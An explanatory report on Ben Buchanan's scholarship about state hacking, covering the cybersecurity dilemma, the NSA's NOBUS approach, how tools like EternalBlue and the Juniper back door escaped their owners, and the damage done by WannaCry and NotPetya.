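# Ben Buchanan on why states lose control of their cyber capabilities

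## Why states build and keep secret hacking tools

Ben Buchanan is a scholar of cyber conflict, or hacking between governments. According to his Harvard Kennedy School biography, he holds a doctorate in war studies from King's College London and was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center. By 2020 he was teaching at Georgetown University and directing a project on cybersecurity and AI at its Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He worked in the White House from 2021 to 2025. He makes most of his argument in two books, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), which some reviewers, including Peters (2021), date to 2016, and *The Hacker and the State* (2020). *Nobody But Us*, a shorter essay, is about American signals intelligence.

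Several recurring technical terms can be explained with an apartment building where every door has the same model of lock. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets a stranger open the lock; in computing, it is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what they are not authorised to do. An exploit is the tool that takes advantage of the flaw, which is a bent piece of metal for the lock and code in computing. The flaw, or the tool that uses it, is called a zero-day as long as the lock's maker does not know about the flaw and so has not fixed it. A patch is the replacement part that the maker sends out after learning of the flaw, and it protects only the doors on which somebody fits it. A worm is like a machine that opens one door, builds a copy of itself and sends the copy on to the next, with nobody directing each step.

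Governments have good reason to keep their hacking tools secret. Booth and Reddie (2026) argue in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* that a missile test can make a threat more credible, whereas publicly demonstrating a hacking tool invites the other side to patch its systems. Buchanan's first book is about why states want such tools years before they have any use for them.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

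A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another state, which then arms in response. John Herz described the problem in the 1950s and Robert Jervis developed it in the 1970s, as Nye, Kollars and colleagues (2018) recount in *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 10-6*, a set of reviews of Buchanan's book with his replies. Jervis thought the danger was greatest when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Buchanan argues from three premises that hacking produces its own version of the dilemma.

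To be able to launch a serious cyber attack in a crisis, a state usually has to gain access to the target's network beforehand. A government can design and test a missile at home, but much of the work on a cyber attack has to happen inside that network. The intruder must find a way in, set up a channel for sending commands, move between machines unnoticed and learn how the system behaves before triggering the attack. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) gives the example of Stuxnet, the code that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It took months if not years of reconnaissance and was so specific to its target that it would not have worked on North Korean centrifuges. Attacks that skip this stage tend to be weak. In 2012, Iranian hackers flooded American banks with traffic, which required no inside access, and did little damage.

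The preparation can be very broad. *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace* (Kello, 2017) retells the book's account of Nitro Zeus, an American operation from the early Obama years. While diplomats negotiated limits on Iran's nuclear programme, US hackers prepared for the talks to fail by hunting for zero-days in Iranian infrastructure, targeting the Fordo nuclear site and penetrating financial, transport and air-defence systems. An article from Air University, the US Air Force's education centre, interprets the more recent Typhoon campaigns, which Washington attributes to China, as similar preparation, in which intruders gained access to American civilian infrastructure so that they could slow US forces in a later crisis.

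States also break into foreign networks to defend their own, a less obvious motive than aggression and the one that creates a dilemma. Buchanan writes that "fully maximizing network security necessitates intrusion into the networks of other actors", because a defender who can watch the adversary at work learns which tools are coming and can prepare for them. In an interview with Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat, he described one such operation. American government hackers identified the computers a Chinese group was using, targeted them and the group's internet provider, learned what the group planned to do next, and blocked it.

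The target of an intrusion cannot tell what the intruder intends, because an intruder who copies files today can use the same access to delete them tomorrow. Buchanan and Cunningham cite some evidence that the operation behind the first Ukrainian blackout, in 2015, began as espionage and only later became an attack. They also quote a 2013 Chinese military text, according to which an operator may "just press a key" to turn surveillance into attack. The intruder cannot credibly reassure the target either, since its purpose could change later. Kello adds that rivals in the classic security dilemma had a fair idea of each other's weapons, while states in the cyber version are unsure of both capabilities and intentions.

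Suppose two states, Arden and Brill, each want only to be left alone. Arden learns that Brill has a hacking unit and breaks into its computers to study the unit's tools and block them. Some months later, Brill's technicians find the intrusion. They can tell that the intruder has long had enough access to wipe the machines, but not that Arden never meant to. Brill expels the intruder and, as a precaution, breaks into Arden's defence ministry to find out what Arden is planning. When Arden finds Brill there, its original suspicion looks well founded, and it searches for more ways into Brill's systems. Neither government deceived itself or wanted a fight, but both now hold exploits and footholds that they would not have sought if they had known each other's intentions.

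Buchanan's book is about fear and escalation, not leaks. He worries that a government will find an intruder in its networks during a crisis, assume the worst and strike first. But his argument also explains why states gather tools and access early, which leaves them with tools they could lose. Besides stronger basic defences and better relations between the major powers, he proposes that states disclose zero-days so that software makers can fix them. He means this to signal restraint by giving up something valuable, but it would also leave states with fewer exploits that could be stolen.

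### The critics, and whether intrusions escalate

The three reviewers in the 2018 roundtable all admired Buchanan's account of how hacking operations work. Their objections concern what he built on it.

Nina Kollars, a scholar of military technology, thinks a theory that covers only states leaves out too many of the people who matter. Skilled hackers move in and out of government work, and a victim may be unable to tell whether a state ordered an attack, encouraged it or merely profited. That doubt could make governments slower to retaliate. She cites Mirai as an example of what non-state hackers can do. This network of hijacked cameras and other household devices knocked out service for thousands of companies in October 2016, and the journalist Brian Krebs traced it to a feud over customers who played the video game Minecraft. Kello makes a similar complaint. Buchanan agreed that non-state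 hackers were the natural next subject, but he doubted that they rival governments, since only China could have turned its national censorship system into the weapon it used against the software site GitHub in 2015. He also remarked briefly in his 2018 reply that large-scale hacking tools often flow "from the state to the individual, not the other way around", a point that bears more directly on the loss of tools than anything in the three premises.

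Rebecca Slayton, a historian of technology, objects to Buchanan's definition because states do not break into other networks mainly to protect their own. The United States and Israel, for example, attacked Iran's centrifuges to prevent an Iranian bomb. She also faults Buchanan for accepting that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, when it would be more accurate to compare particular attackers with particular defenders. She suspects that officials who talk up the attacker's advantage are often asking for bigger budgets. Buchanan answered that he had never claimed a general advantage for attackers and agreed that the balance depends on the particular attacker and defender. He said that policymakers' beliefs drive a security dilemma, and that many policymakers believe offence has the advantage. This is a fair defence of his logic, though Kello had also understood Buchanan to accept the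 attacker's advantage. It is a weaker answer to the point about budgets, because if part of the fear comes from agencies and security firms at home, reassurance between rival states will not remove all of it.

The strongest objection comes from the political scientist Jon Lindsay. He accepts that states have strong reasons to keep breaking into each other's networks, but calls it "a logical leap" to conclude that this leads to instability. He cites war games that Jacquelyn Schneider ran with American officials and military personnel. The players avoided cyber operations early in a crisis because they seemed too provocative, and later because conventional weapons seemed more effective. Hacking may appeal to governments precisely when they want to compete without going to war. Lindsay also notes that an intruder who attacks reveals the exploit and loses the intelligence it was providing, which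 is a reason to keep spying quietly.

Buchanan called the evidence mixed. He granted that, as of early 2018, no state had answered a cyber attack with a physical strike, but he also cited two episodes from the late 1990s. In Solar Sunrise, American officials feared that an intrusion into military networks was the prelude to an Iraqi attack. The culprits were in fact three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. During Moonlight Maze, a Russian espionage campaign, the deputy secretary of defence told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". Officials misread the intrusion in both cases, but neither case shows them escalating as a result. Neither happened during a crisis between great powers, which is when Buchanan sees the danger.

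He later looked for better evidence with Fiona Cunningham, a specialist on Chinese strategy. They examined American and Chinese documents for signs that a discovered intrusion could push a crisis into war. American officials recognised the risk and had taken steps to manage it. Chinese military writers recognised that spying and attack preparation look alike, but did not discuss what might follow if the other side confused them. The two governments had no crisis line dedicated to cyber incidents. These findings could mean that accidental escalation is a real danger, or that neither government thinks hacking is worth a war. Buchanan and Cunningham said their evidence neither clearly supported the escalation claim nor showed the risk to be a myth.

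Most later work has found evidence against the fear that cyber operations lead to escalation. In *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace*, Lonergan and Lonergan (2023) found no pattern of increasingly severe violence. Their chapter *Patterns of Escalation in Cyberspace* examines several years of recorded incidents between pairs of rival states, focusing on the cases where escalation was most likely. Booth and Reddie ran a war game 394 times with 1,090 players, who chose an action, heard the other players' threats and could then change their minds. Players facing a threat were as likely to abandon a planned cyber attack as a conventional one, and Booth and Reddie conclude that cyber operations may be less escalatory than once feared. However, a game cannot reproduce the pressure on real leaders, and this one did not test what happens when a state mistakes spying for sabotage.

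One recent count seems to point the other way. In *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation*, Arfaoui, Engebretson and Harrath (2026) coded 54 publicly documented campaigns from 2007 to 2025 and labelled 33 of them escalatory. The disagreement is mostly about what "escalatory" means. Their rule is based on a campaign's impact, its links to a state and to a crisis, and its duration, so a campaign can qualify while remaining well below armed conflict. The count is evidence that hacking between states can be serious and sustained, but not that it leads to war.

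The prediction of a spiral into war remains unproven, and the evidence so far leans against it. The claim that states will keep intruding early, for defensive as well as offensive reasons, is much better supported, and even Lindsay found it persuasive.

### Shaping and signaling

*The Hacker and the State* moves closer to Lindsay's picture of constant competition short of war. Buchanan argues that hacking is a poor way to signal but a good way to shape. Signaling means showing an opponent what you can or will do in the hope of changing its behaviour, as NATO does when it holds exercises near Russia. Shaping means changing the situation itself. In the interview with Kuo, Buchanan compared signaling to influencing how another poker player plays a hand, and shaping to stacking the deck or stealing cards.

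Hacking is a poor way to send a signal, because a signal needs a known sender and a clear message. A hacking operation usually depends on the victim not noticing it, and those behind it want to be able to deny it afterwards (Lorci 2024, in a review of *The Hacker and the State*). Buchanan illustrates this by comparing two attacks (Calcara 2020, in another review of the book). Stuxnet worked in secret and damaged Iran's programme. The Iranian hackers who attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco wanted the Saudis to know who had done it, and they caused heavy economic losses but did not change Saudi policy.

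At the Wilson Center's *Book Launch*, Buchanan sorted nearly all state hacking into espionage, attack and destabilisation. Espionage includes American collection of data through technology companies and cables on American soil. Attack includes Stuxnet, the Aramco operation and the Ukrainian blackouts. The main case of destabilisation is Russia's interference in the 2016 US election, where the line between shaping and signaling is less clear than the thesis suggests. Buchanan told GJIA, Georgetown's journal of international affairs, that the White House had held back from punishing Russia partly because it worried about what Russian hackers might do on election day, and that this "might be a case of deterrence in cyberspace". If so, Russia's hacking capability changed American behaviour, whether or not Moscow meant to send a message.

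In his first book, Buchanan argues that states need hacking tools early because preparation is slow. His second book adds another reason to hoard them. States use these tools every day, and a tool that works best unseen is worth hiding for as long as it works.

### Two ways to lose control

Buchanan's cases include two kinds of failure. The first is loss of the tool, in which a capability reaches people its owner did not choose, through leak, theft, sale, copying or independent discovery. This happened when the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency. The second is loss of control over effects, in which an operation harms systems outside its intended targets, as the Russian NotPetya attack did. These labels are this report's, not Buchanan's. Either failure can happen without the other, since a thief can aim a stolen exploit at a single victim, and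 a worm that was never stolen can spread far beyond its intended network.

Buchanan and Cunningham write that an attacker's ability to limit unintended consequences depends on how well it has studied the target, so early access for reconnaissance ought to help confine the harm. But preparation does not guarantee restraint. Buchanan and Cunningham count NotPetya, for example, among the attacks that hackers prepared from inside. Early access also means keeping tools secret for longer, which gives others more time to get hold of them.

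## How secret tools escape their owners

In the Second World War, the United States and Nazi Germany used different cipher machines, so breaking the German Enigma did not weaken the American SIGABA. Buchanan opens his 2017 essay *Nobody But Us* with these two machines because that separation has largely disappeared. Governments, terrorists and ordinary citizens now use the same operating systems and phones, and their data passes through the same routers. If the NSA finds a flaw in Windows and keeps it secret to spy on a foreign army, American government computers remain vulnerable to the same flaw.

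The American way around this problem is called NOBUS, for "nobody but us". The United States tries to secure communications against every form of interception except those so difficult that only it can carry them out. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said the agency applied this idea to flaws in widely used software by asking who else could exploit them. His example was an encryption weakness that was useless to anyone without "four acres" of supercomputers in the basement. He said the NSA was not "ethically or legally compelled to try to patch" a flaw like that.

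Hayden chose an easy case. Buchanan cites an estimate that it would cost several hundred million dollars to build a computer able to crack, once a year, one of the large prime numbers on which much encryption relies. Few governments could afford such a computer, and it would be too large to steal. With a flaw in Windows, the American advantage is only knowing about it, so anyone who learns of the flaw or gets a copy of the exploit has the same advantage.

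Either kind of advantage depends on the United States being more capable than everyone else, and Buchanan thinks its lead is shrinking. Rivals have become more skilled. The spread of strong encryption has also made tapping cables less useful, which gives agencies more reason to break into phones and computers directly. That pushes them towards software exploits, which are the easiest capabilities to lose.

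### The Juniper back door

Juniper makes internet hardware. Its customers included AT&T, NATO and the US government, but also many foreign organisations that the NSA would plausibly want to spy on. In 2008, somebody changed Juniper's code in a way that made its encryption vulnerable through a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA had already put a back door in this generator, a deliberate weakness that anyone who knew its secret could exploit.

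Encryption needs numbers that nobody can predict. Dual_EC_DRBG produces them from a hidden number, *s*, and two fixed public points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. In each round it outputs most of the x-coordinate of *sQ*, then uses the x-coordinate of *sP* as its next hidden number. An outsider who sees *sQ* cannot work out *sP*. But whoever picks the two points can choose them so that *P* = *eQ*, where *e* is a number that nobody else knows. That person can then multiply *sQ* by *e* to get *sP* and predict every number that follows.

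A rival could study the generator for years without calculating *e*, which makes it look like a strong case for NOBUS. In 2012, however, an intruder got into Juniper's code and replaced the constants with its own. The cryptographer Matthew Green compared this to re-keying a lock that someone else had installed. The new constants let the intruder decrypt traffic, and would have made the old secret useless on any device that ran the altered code. Less than two years later, the same intruder or another one added a password that gave complete control of the affected hardware.

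Nobody has proved that the NSA was behind the 2008 change, and Juniper denies having acted at the agency's direction. Buchanan infers the NSA's role from its tampering with the generator, its secret efforts to weaken American encryption products and its broad mandate to collect intelligence. He thinks the 2012 intruder was quite likely a foreign intelligence service. If both inferences are right, a rival of the United States took over an American back door without learning its secret, a possibility that Hayden's test does not cover.

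### EternalBlue and the Shadow Brokers

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Server Message Block, a part of Windows. A hacker with a foothold on one machine could use it to quickly take over others on the same network. One NSA employee compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". The agency reportedly used it in secret for five years without telling Microsoft. Some staff understood the danger, and one said the whole Department of Defense would be vulnerable if the exploit got into the wrong hands.

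In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began posting NSA documents and tools online. It released samples and offered the rest in what Buchanan calls a fake auction. The NSA realised that the group's access had reduced the value of its EternalBlue exploit. Someone, probably the NSA in Buchanan's view, then warned Microsoft anonymously, and Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. According to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity team for the European Union's institutions, the Shadow Brokers published their main collection, which included EternalBlue, on 14 April. About a month later, attackers used the exploit in the WannaCry ransomware outbreak.

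The patch arrived before publication but seven months after the first posts. During those months, the Shadow Brokers presumably had a working exploit for an unfixed flaw in Windows. Buchanan calls the NSA's earlier decision to keep the flaw secret a judgement call that outsiders can hardly assess without knowing what intelligence the NSA gained from it.

It is well established that the tools came from the NSA, but the Shadow Brokers have still not been publicly identified. Buchanan wrote in 2017 that some people assumed they were Russian. The security technologist Bruce Schneier went a little further in *Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014*, a 2021 post on his blog Schneier on Security, describing them as Russian hackers who were "probably government affiliated". It has also not been publicly established how they got the tools. They may have broken into an NSA system, had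 help from an insider or, as Buchanan suggests, discovered the tools while the agency was using them.

### Tools captured in use

An attacker who uses an exploit has to send code to the target's computer, and a watchful target may keep a copy. States can therefore acquire each other's tools through the defensive spying at the centre of the cybersecurity dilemma, in which one state studies another's hackers in order to block them.

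The first well-documented case became public in 2019. The security company Symantec reported in *Buckeye* that a hacking group of that name had used "Equation Group" tools on 31 March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers' first post. Symantec does not name countries, but CBS News explained that Buckeye is linked to China and that Equation Group is the security industry's name for the NSA. Buckeye first attacked a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, a school or university in Belgium. It installed a version of DoublePulsar, a back door that the Shadow Brokers published the following year.

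Several details suggest that Buckeye had not received an early copy of the Shadow Brokers' collection. Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar worked on newer versions of Windows than the leaked one and had an extra layer of disguise, possibly added by the original developers. Buckeye delivered the back door with its own exploit tool, which combined a flaw that NSA tools also used with a second zero-day that did not appear in the leak. It never used the control software the NSA had built to manage such tools. Symantec's best guess is that Buckeye rebuilt what it needed from captured network traffic, perhaps after watching an NSA attack. Symantec thought it less likely that Buckeye got the tools from a badly secured NSA server or a rogue insider.

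*The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), a report from the security company Check Point, describes an earlier and more direct copy. By 2013, the NSA had an exploit called EpMe that gave someone already inside a Windows machine full control of it. According to Check Point's summary, a Chinese group known as APT31 cloned EpMe in 2014 and was using the copy by 2015. Check Point has evidence that the group worked from an actual sample of the American exploit rather than discovering the flaw independently. The sample could have come from an NSA operation against a Chinese target, from an NSA operation on a third party's network that the Chinese were also watching, or from a Chinese attack on the NSA's own infrastructure.

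Microsoft did not fix the flaw until March 2017, after the American defence company Lockheed Martin caught the Chinese copy and reported it. Check Point takes Lockheed Martin's involvement as a hint that the copy's target was American. If so, the NSA's silence left an American organisation exposed to the NSA's own exploit, which is the outcome NOBUS was supposed to prevent.

### Insiders and brokers

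In 2017, WikiLeaks published CIA hacking tools known as Vault 7. They included exploits for devices such as smart televisions and code for hiding the agency's role in an operation. Buchanan thought the leak had destroyed the tools' NOBUS value, though he noted that many of them needed physical access to the device and so were of limited use to ordinary hackers. The source was an insider. A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison in 2024 for the leak and other crimes.

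Buchanan also mentions Hal Martin, a contractor who took home a huge quantity of classified NSA material. He received a nine-year sentence in 2019 for keeping it, but prosecutors never publicly showed that he had passed anything to the Shadow Brokers. His case is good evidence that an insider could remove secrets on a large scale, but it provides little evidence of how EternalBlue got out.

A clearer case of tools being sold reached court in 2025. Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the United States and its allies. He had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, Uren (2025) reported in Lawfare. Williams admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. The contracts also provided for further payments for continuing support,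 according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The company put its loss at $35 million. According to MeriTalk, the US Treasury said that the broker, Operation Zero, had resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user.

Buchanan's essay is mostly about what intelligence agencies can keep secret. The Williams case shows that when a government buys exploits from a private supplier, keeping them secret also depends on how well the supplier controls its own staff. A disloyal employee can sell them to a broker like Operation Zero.

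The route is much less certain for Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traced it through three sets of users in 2025. In February, Google captured parts of the kit that a surveillance company's customer was using. By the summer, suspected Russian spies had planted it on Ukrainian websites, where it attacked selected visitors from one area. Late in the year, criminals operating from China were using the complete kit on fake financial sites to attack vulnerable iPhones from any country and steal from cryptocurrency wallets. Google could not establish how the kit had passed between these users, but suspected a market in "second hand" exploits.

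Coruna may have started as an American tool. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of it, in an account quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The court case has not confirmed that Williams sold it, and Schneier, in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026), treats that explanation as speculation. Resale is the most likely explanation for at least part of Coruna's spread, but how it first got from its makers to people they had not chosen remains unexplained.

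### How often others find the same flaw

A state can also lose its advantage without theft or copying if someone else independently finds the same flaw. Two 2017 studies produced quite different estimates of how often this happens.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-day exploits. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of a secret stockpile in a year, and that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other common software. They found that 15 to 20 per cent had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

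The difference matters a great deal for a flaw that an agency keeps as long as the NSA kept EternalBlue. If the chance of rediscovery in any one year is a constant *r*, the chance that somebody else finds the flaw within five years is 1 − (1 − *r*)⁵. This is about 25 per cent with RAND's figure and between 56 and 67 per cent with the other study's range. The NSA's bet therefore looks reasonable on RAND's estimate but poor on the other study's.

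The two studies' results probably differ because they sampled different kinds of flaws. RAND's exploits came from people who wanted to keep them secret and may have looked in places that others neglected. The second study used flaws that researchers had reported to software makers, often after many people had searched the same popular programs. An NSA exploit is arguably more like those in RAND's sample, though many people search Windows for flaws. Both methods would miss a foreign agency that found a flaw and kept it secret, which is the kind of rediscovery that would worry the NSA most.

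Even a reliable figure for the rediscovery rate would cover only part of the risk. Apart from Juniper, where the intruder found a weakness that somebody had planted, the losses described above seem to have come from copying, theft or sale, which a low rediscovery rate does not prevent.

### Disclosing a flaw, and the patches nobody installs

Instead of keeping a flaw secret, a government can report it to the software maker. Officials in the Obama White House said that, as a general rule, the government tried to exploit flaws in its targets' software and to report flaws in American software. The rule leaves open what to do about a product like Windows, which both Americans and the targets use. Disclosure protects everyone who installs the patch and may make other countries trust the United States more. But NSA staff described the intelligence EternalBlue brought in as "unreal", and the agency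 would have lost at least some of it by disclosing the flaw earlier.

Buchanan adds that an agency loses less by disclosing a flaw than it might seem, because many targets do not update their software and the agency can go on using the flaw against them. Everyone else can use it against them too. Hackers used EternalBlue to infect hundreds of thousands of computers after Microsoft had released the patch, because the owners had not installed it. Advocates of disclosure can reply that those owners had only two months, and that a patch issued years earlier would have reached many more machines. They are probably right, but later experience with iPhones suggests that many devices remain exposed even long after a patch is released.

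Apple fixed one of the main flaws Coruna exploited in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw anyone use the kit. In November 2026, *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) described criminals buying online advertisements to spread exploits from Coruna and DarkSword, a newer kit. Opening the page behind an advertisement was enough to infect a phone with out-of-date software. The campaign had used more than 480 web domains since May and targeted over 47 countries.

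On 30 November, WhatsApp announced that it would require everyone with a vulnerable version of Apple's software to update, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026). WhatsApp did not name the malware, though The Hacker News thought Coruna and DarkSword were the likely cause. Compulsory updates address Buchanan's objection more directly than disclosure alone does, but they are harder to impose on a hospital or factory whose equipment may stop working after an update.

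In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan proposed disclosing zero-days as a signal of restraint. He is more cautious in *Nobody But Us*, where he rejects both giving up all espionage capabilities and using them without limit. He advises the United States to use NOBUS capabilities "when most needed—but only then". Each use gives the target a chance to capture the tool and security companies a chance to find and publicise it. When the police use an exploit, a court may demand to know how it works, and the FBI has dropped cases rather than explain it.

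This advice fits the Buckeye case well, and probably Jian too, but it would have done little to stop Schulte or Williams, who took tools from the places that made them. Agencies that followed it would also have to hold back their most useful tools, although the main attraction of hacking, as Buchanan describes it in *The Hacker and the State*, is that states can do it every day. He writes that there is "no silver bullet" and presents the decline of NOBUS as an uncomfortable fact for which he has no full remedy.

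## What happened when the tools were reused

In the eleven weeks after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, North Korea and Russia each built it into a worm. North Korea's WannaCry spread in May 2017 and Russia's NotPetya in June. WannaCry relied on EternalBlue much more than NotPetya did, though people often mention the two together as results of the NSA losing the exploit. NotPetya also raises the question of how much control its makers had over what they released, which has little to do with the leak.

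### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, code that encrypts a victim's files and demands money to unlock them. The EternalBlue exploit made it a worm that could spread from one unpatched Windows machine to another, across the internet as well as inside an office network, without anyone clicking a link or opening an attachment. It infected about 230,000 machines in roughly the first seven hours, according to Halstead and Righetti's report for the research organisation GovAI, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026). Hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) were among the best-known victims.

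North Korea's hackers had to supply the part meant to earn money, and it worked badly. They could not match a payment to a particular computer, and very few victims paid.

The worm also contained an off switch. Each copy tried to reach a gibberish web address and did not encrypt the machine if a live page answered. About seven hours into the outbreak, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address for a small fee, and the damage slowed sharply. It is unclear why the makers included this check. Hutchins has suggested that the worm got out earlier than they intended. Kryptos Logic, the security company he worked for, claimed that the switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections, though that figure includes repeat infections of the same machines.

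The US government publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017. In September 2018, the Department of Justice announced charges against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over WannaCry and other attacks.

### NotPetya

The hackers behind NotPetya, whom researchers call Sandworm, belong to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. They had already caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer reconstructs their operations from forensic reports and interviews in Ukraine.

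By May 2017, Sandworm had broken into the update server for M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. The program's maker had not updated the server since 2013. On 22 June, the hackers sent M.E.Doc's customers an update with NotPetya hidden inside, and on 27 June they activated it. The code spread through each victim's network and then destroyed the data on the machines it reached. The ransom demand it displayed was a deception, because no decryption key existed.

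EternalBlue helped NotPetya spread between machines inside a company, but played no part in getting it in. It was also only one of the worm's methods of spreading. NotPetya stole login credentials from infected machines and used them to enter others, so a computer with Microsoft's patch could still be infected. Without EternalBlue, WannaCry would have been ordinary ransomware with no obvious way to spread by itself. NotPetya could still have entered companies and spread, though it is hard to say how much less damage it would have done.

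The worm hit organisations in 65 countries. It entered the shipping company Maersk through a single computer in the Ukrainian office that had M.E.Doc installed, and nearly wiped all of the company's data. One crucial backup survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the machine offline shortly before. The worm also hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft.

The American, British and Australian governments blamed Russia in February 2018, as Ukraine already had. The US government imposed sanctions the next month, and in October 2020 the Department of Justice charged six GRU officers.

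### How much damage the worms did

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused roughly $1 billion in damage (with a range of $1–4 billion) and NotPetya roughly $10 billion (with a range of $3–10 billion). They acknowledge that both estimates involve a lot of guesswork.

The higher NotPetya figure comes from a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, the only one Halstead and Righetti found that explains its method. They added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine. They then compared businesses that depended on those companies with similar businesses that did not, and found a further $7.3 billion in lost revenue. The $9.1 billion total may be too high, because a sale one firm loses can go to a rival or happen later. It may also be too low, because it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine, where about three quarters of the infections occurred.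 When Halstead and Righetti adjust for the missing victims, they get about $17 billion, well above the top of their own range.

The lower figure, $2.6 billion, is based on a claim by Ukraine's finance minister that NotPetya cost the country 0.5 per cent of its GDP. Halstead and Righetti use this claim to work out a cost per infected machine, which they raise for richer countries. Maschmeyer also uses the 0.5 per cent figure, but he presents it as an established effect on Ukraine's economy. Both works cite the same Ukrainian news article, which appeared eleven days after the attack, too soon for anyone to have measured a change in annual GDP. In that article, the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such figures "rather arbitrary calculations". Halstead and Righetti's number of infections is just as uncertain, because they base it on Maschmeyer's figure of 500,000 machines in Ukraine, which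 he got from one anonymous security expert in Kyiv.

The WannaCry estimates are even weaker. The $4 billion upper estimate assumes that each infected machine cost as much as it did with NotPetya, so any error in the NotPetya estimate carries over. The $1 billion figure starts from a study that found about £6 million of costs in English hospitals. Halstead and Righetti scale this up to the whole NHS and then to the world, and say they have little confidence in the result. According to a footnote in their report, two published estimates of the NHS's costs imply a global total between $4.4 billion and $68 billion if the world economy suffered in the same proportion as the NHS.

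NotPetya probably cost several times as much as WannaCry, since it did more damage to each machine and appears to have reached more of them. The dollar figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude, as is Halstead and Righetti's estimate that worst-case versions of the two worms could have done about $100 billion of damage in 2017. Their simple models for that scenario produced figures from $6 billion to several trillion.

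### What Buchanan made of them

*Review of John Arquilla, Bitskrieg* (Samuel, 2022) also covers *The Hacker and the State*. According to Samuel, Buchanan treats the exposure of the NSA's tools as a form of destabilisation, with an intelligence agency as the victim. In this account, WannaCry and NotPetya were consequences of that exposure for businesses around the world. Samuel puts the combined losses from the two attacks at around $14 billion.

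In another review, *The New Normal*, Swan summarises Buchanan as arguing more generally that hackers cannot easily inflict a carefully chosen amount of harm. If an attack achieves too little, they often cannot try again, because the victim has found the tool and countered it. Buchanan uses this argument to explain why hacking is a poor way to signal, but it also applies to attacks that do too much. Calcara quotes his conclusion that the harm hackers can do is growing faster than efforts to deter or defend against them.

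The political scientist Joshua Rovner had written in War on the Rocks that concerns about the unintended consequences of cyber attacks "may be exaggerated", partly because Stuxnet had caused little lasting trouble after it became public. Buchanan (2017) had already replied in the summer of 2017, in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*, that Stuxnet was a bad case to generalise from because its makers had worried a great deal about collateral damage and built in extensive checks. He quoted the former White House official Richard Clarke, who said the code looked as if "a team of Washington lawyers" had written it. Buchanan thought these precautions had almost certainly limited the harm when the worm got out, and that Stuxnet was "probably the exception".

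### What keeps a cyber weapon discriminate

A weapon is discriminate if its harm can be, and is, confined to its intended targets. Stuxnet was discriminate even though it spread widely. The centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, were not connected to the internet, so the code had to travel from machine to machine until it got inside. It turned up on computers in Indonesia, India and the United States as well as Iran. But as Segal (2016) explains, it would destroy centrifuges only when it detected that it was on a computer at Natanz.

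In a 2017 paper on limiting the undesired impact of cyber weapons, Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin set out two conditions that a discriminate cyber weapon must meet. First, its user must be able to direct it against explicitly designated targets. This requires detailed intelligence about the target, and the weapon must be able to check that it has reached the right place. Second, when used against such a target, it must minimise significant harm to everyone else. How it spreads also matters, because a worm can clog a network even if it carries no destructive code.

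The second condition is harder to meet because computers depend on each other in ways an attacker may not see. A foreign ministry's mail server may also carry the health ministry's mail. Damaging a computer can cause more trouble than destroying it, since other systems may detect a dead connection but keep using corrupted data.

The table applies these conditions to Stuxnet and the two worms of 2017.

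| | Could its makers direct it at designated targets? | Did it minimise harm to others? |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Yes. It checked for the equipment at Natanz before doing damage. | Largely. It infected computers in several countries but destroyed equipment only at Natanz. |
| WannaCry | No. It spread to any vulnerable Windows machine it could reach. | No. The off switch helped only after an outsider happened to trigger it. |
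| NotPetya | Partly. It entered through a Ukrainian tax program, then spread to whatever it could reach inside each network. | No. It destroyed data at companies and hospitals far from Ukraine. |

Bellovin, Landau and Lin conclude that cyber weapons are not indiscriminate by nature, and Stuxnet alone is enough to support that. Stuxnet is weaker evidence of how states usually behave. Their main examples of targeted attacks, those on Estonia, Georgia, Iran and Sony, all predate 2017. Stuxnet's makers also had a selfish reason to be careful. They needed to break centrifuges repeatedly over a long period, and damage elsewhere could have led somebody to investigate and find the code. Sandworm had no such reason with NotPetya, since an attack that wipes thousands of computers on the same day cannot stay hidden.

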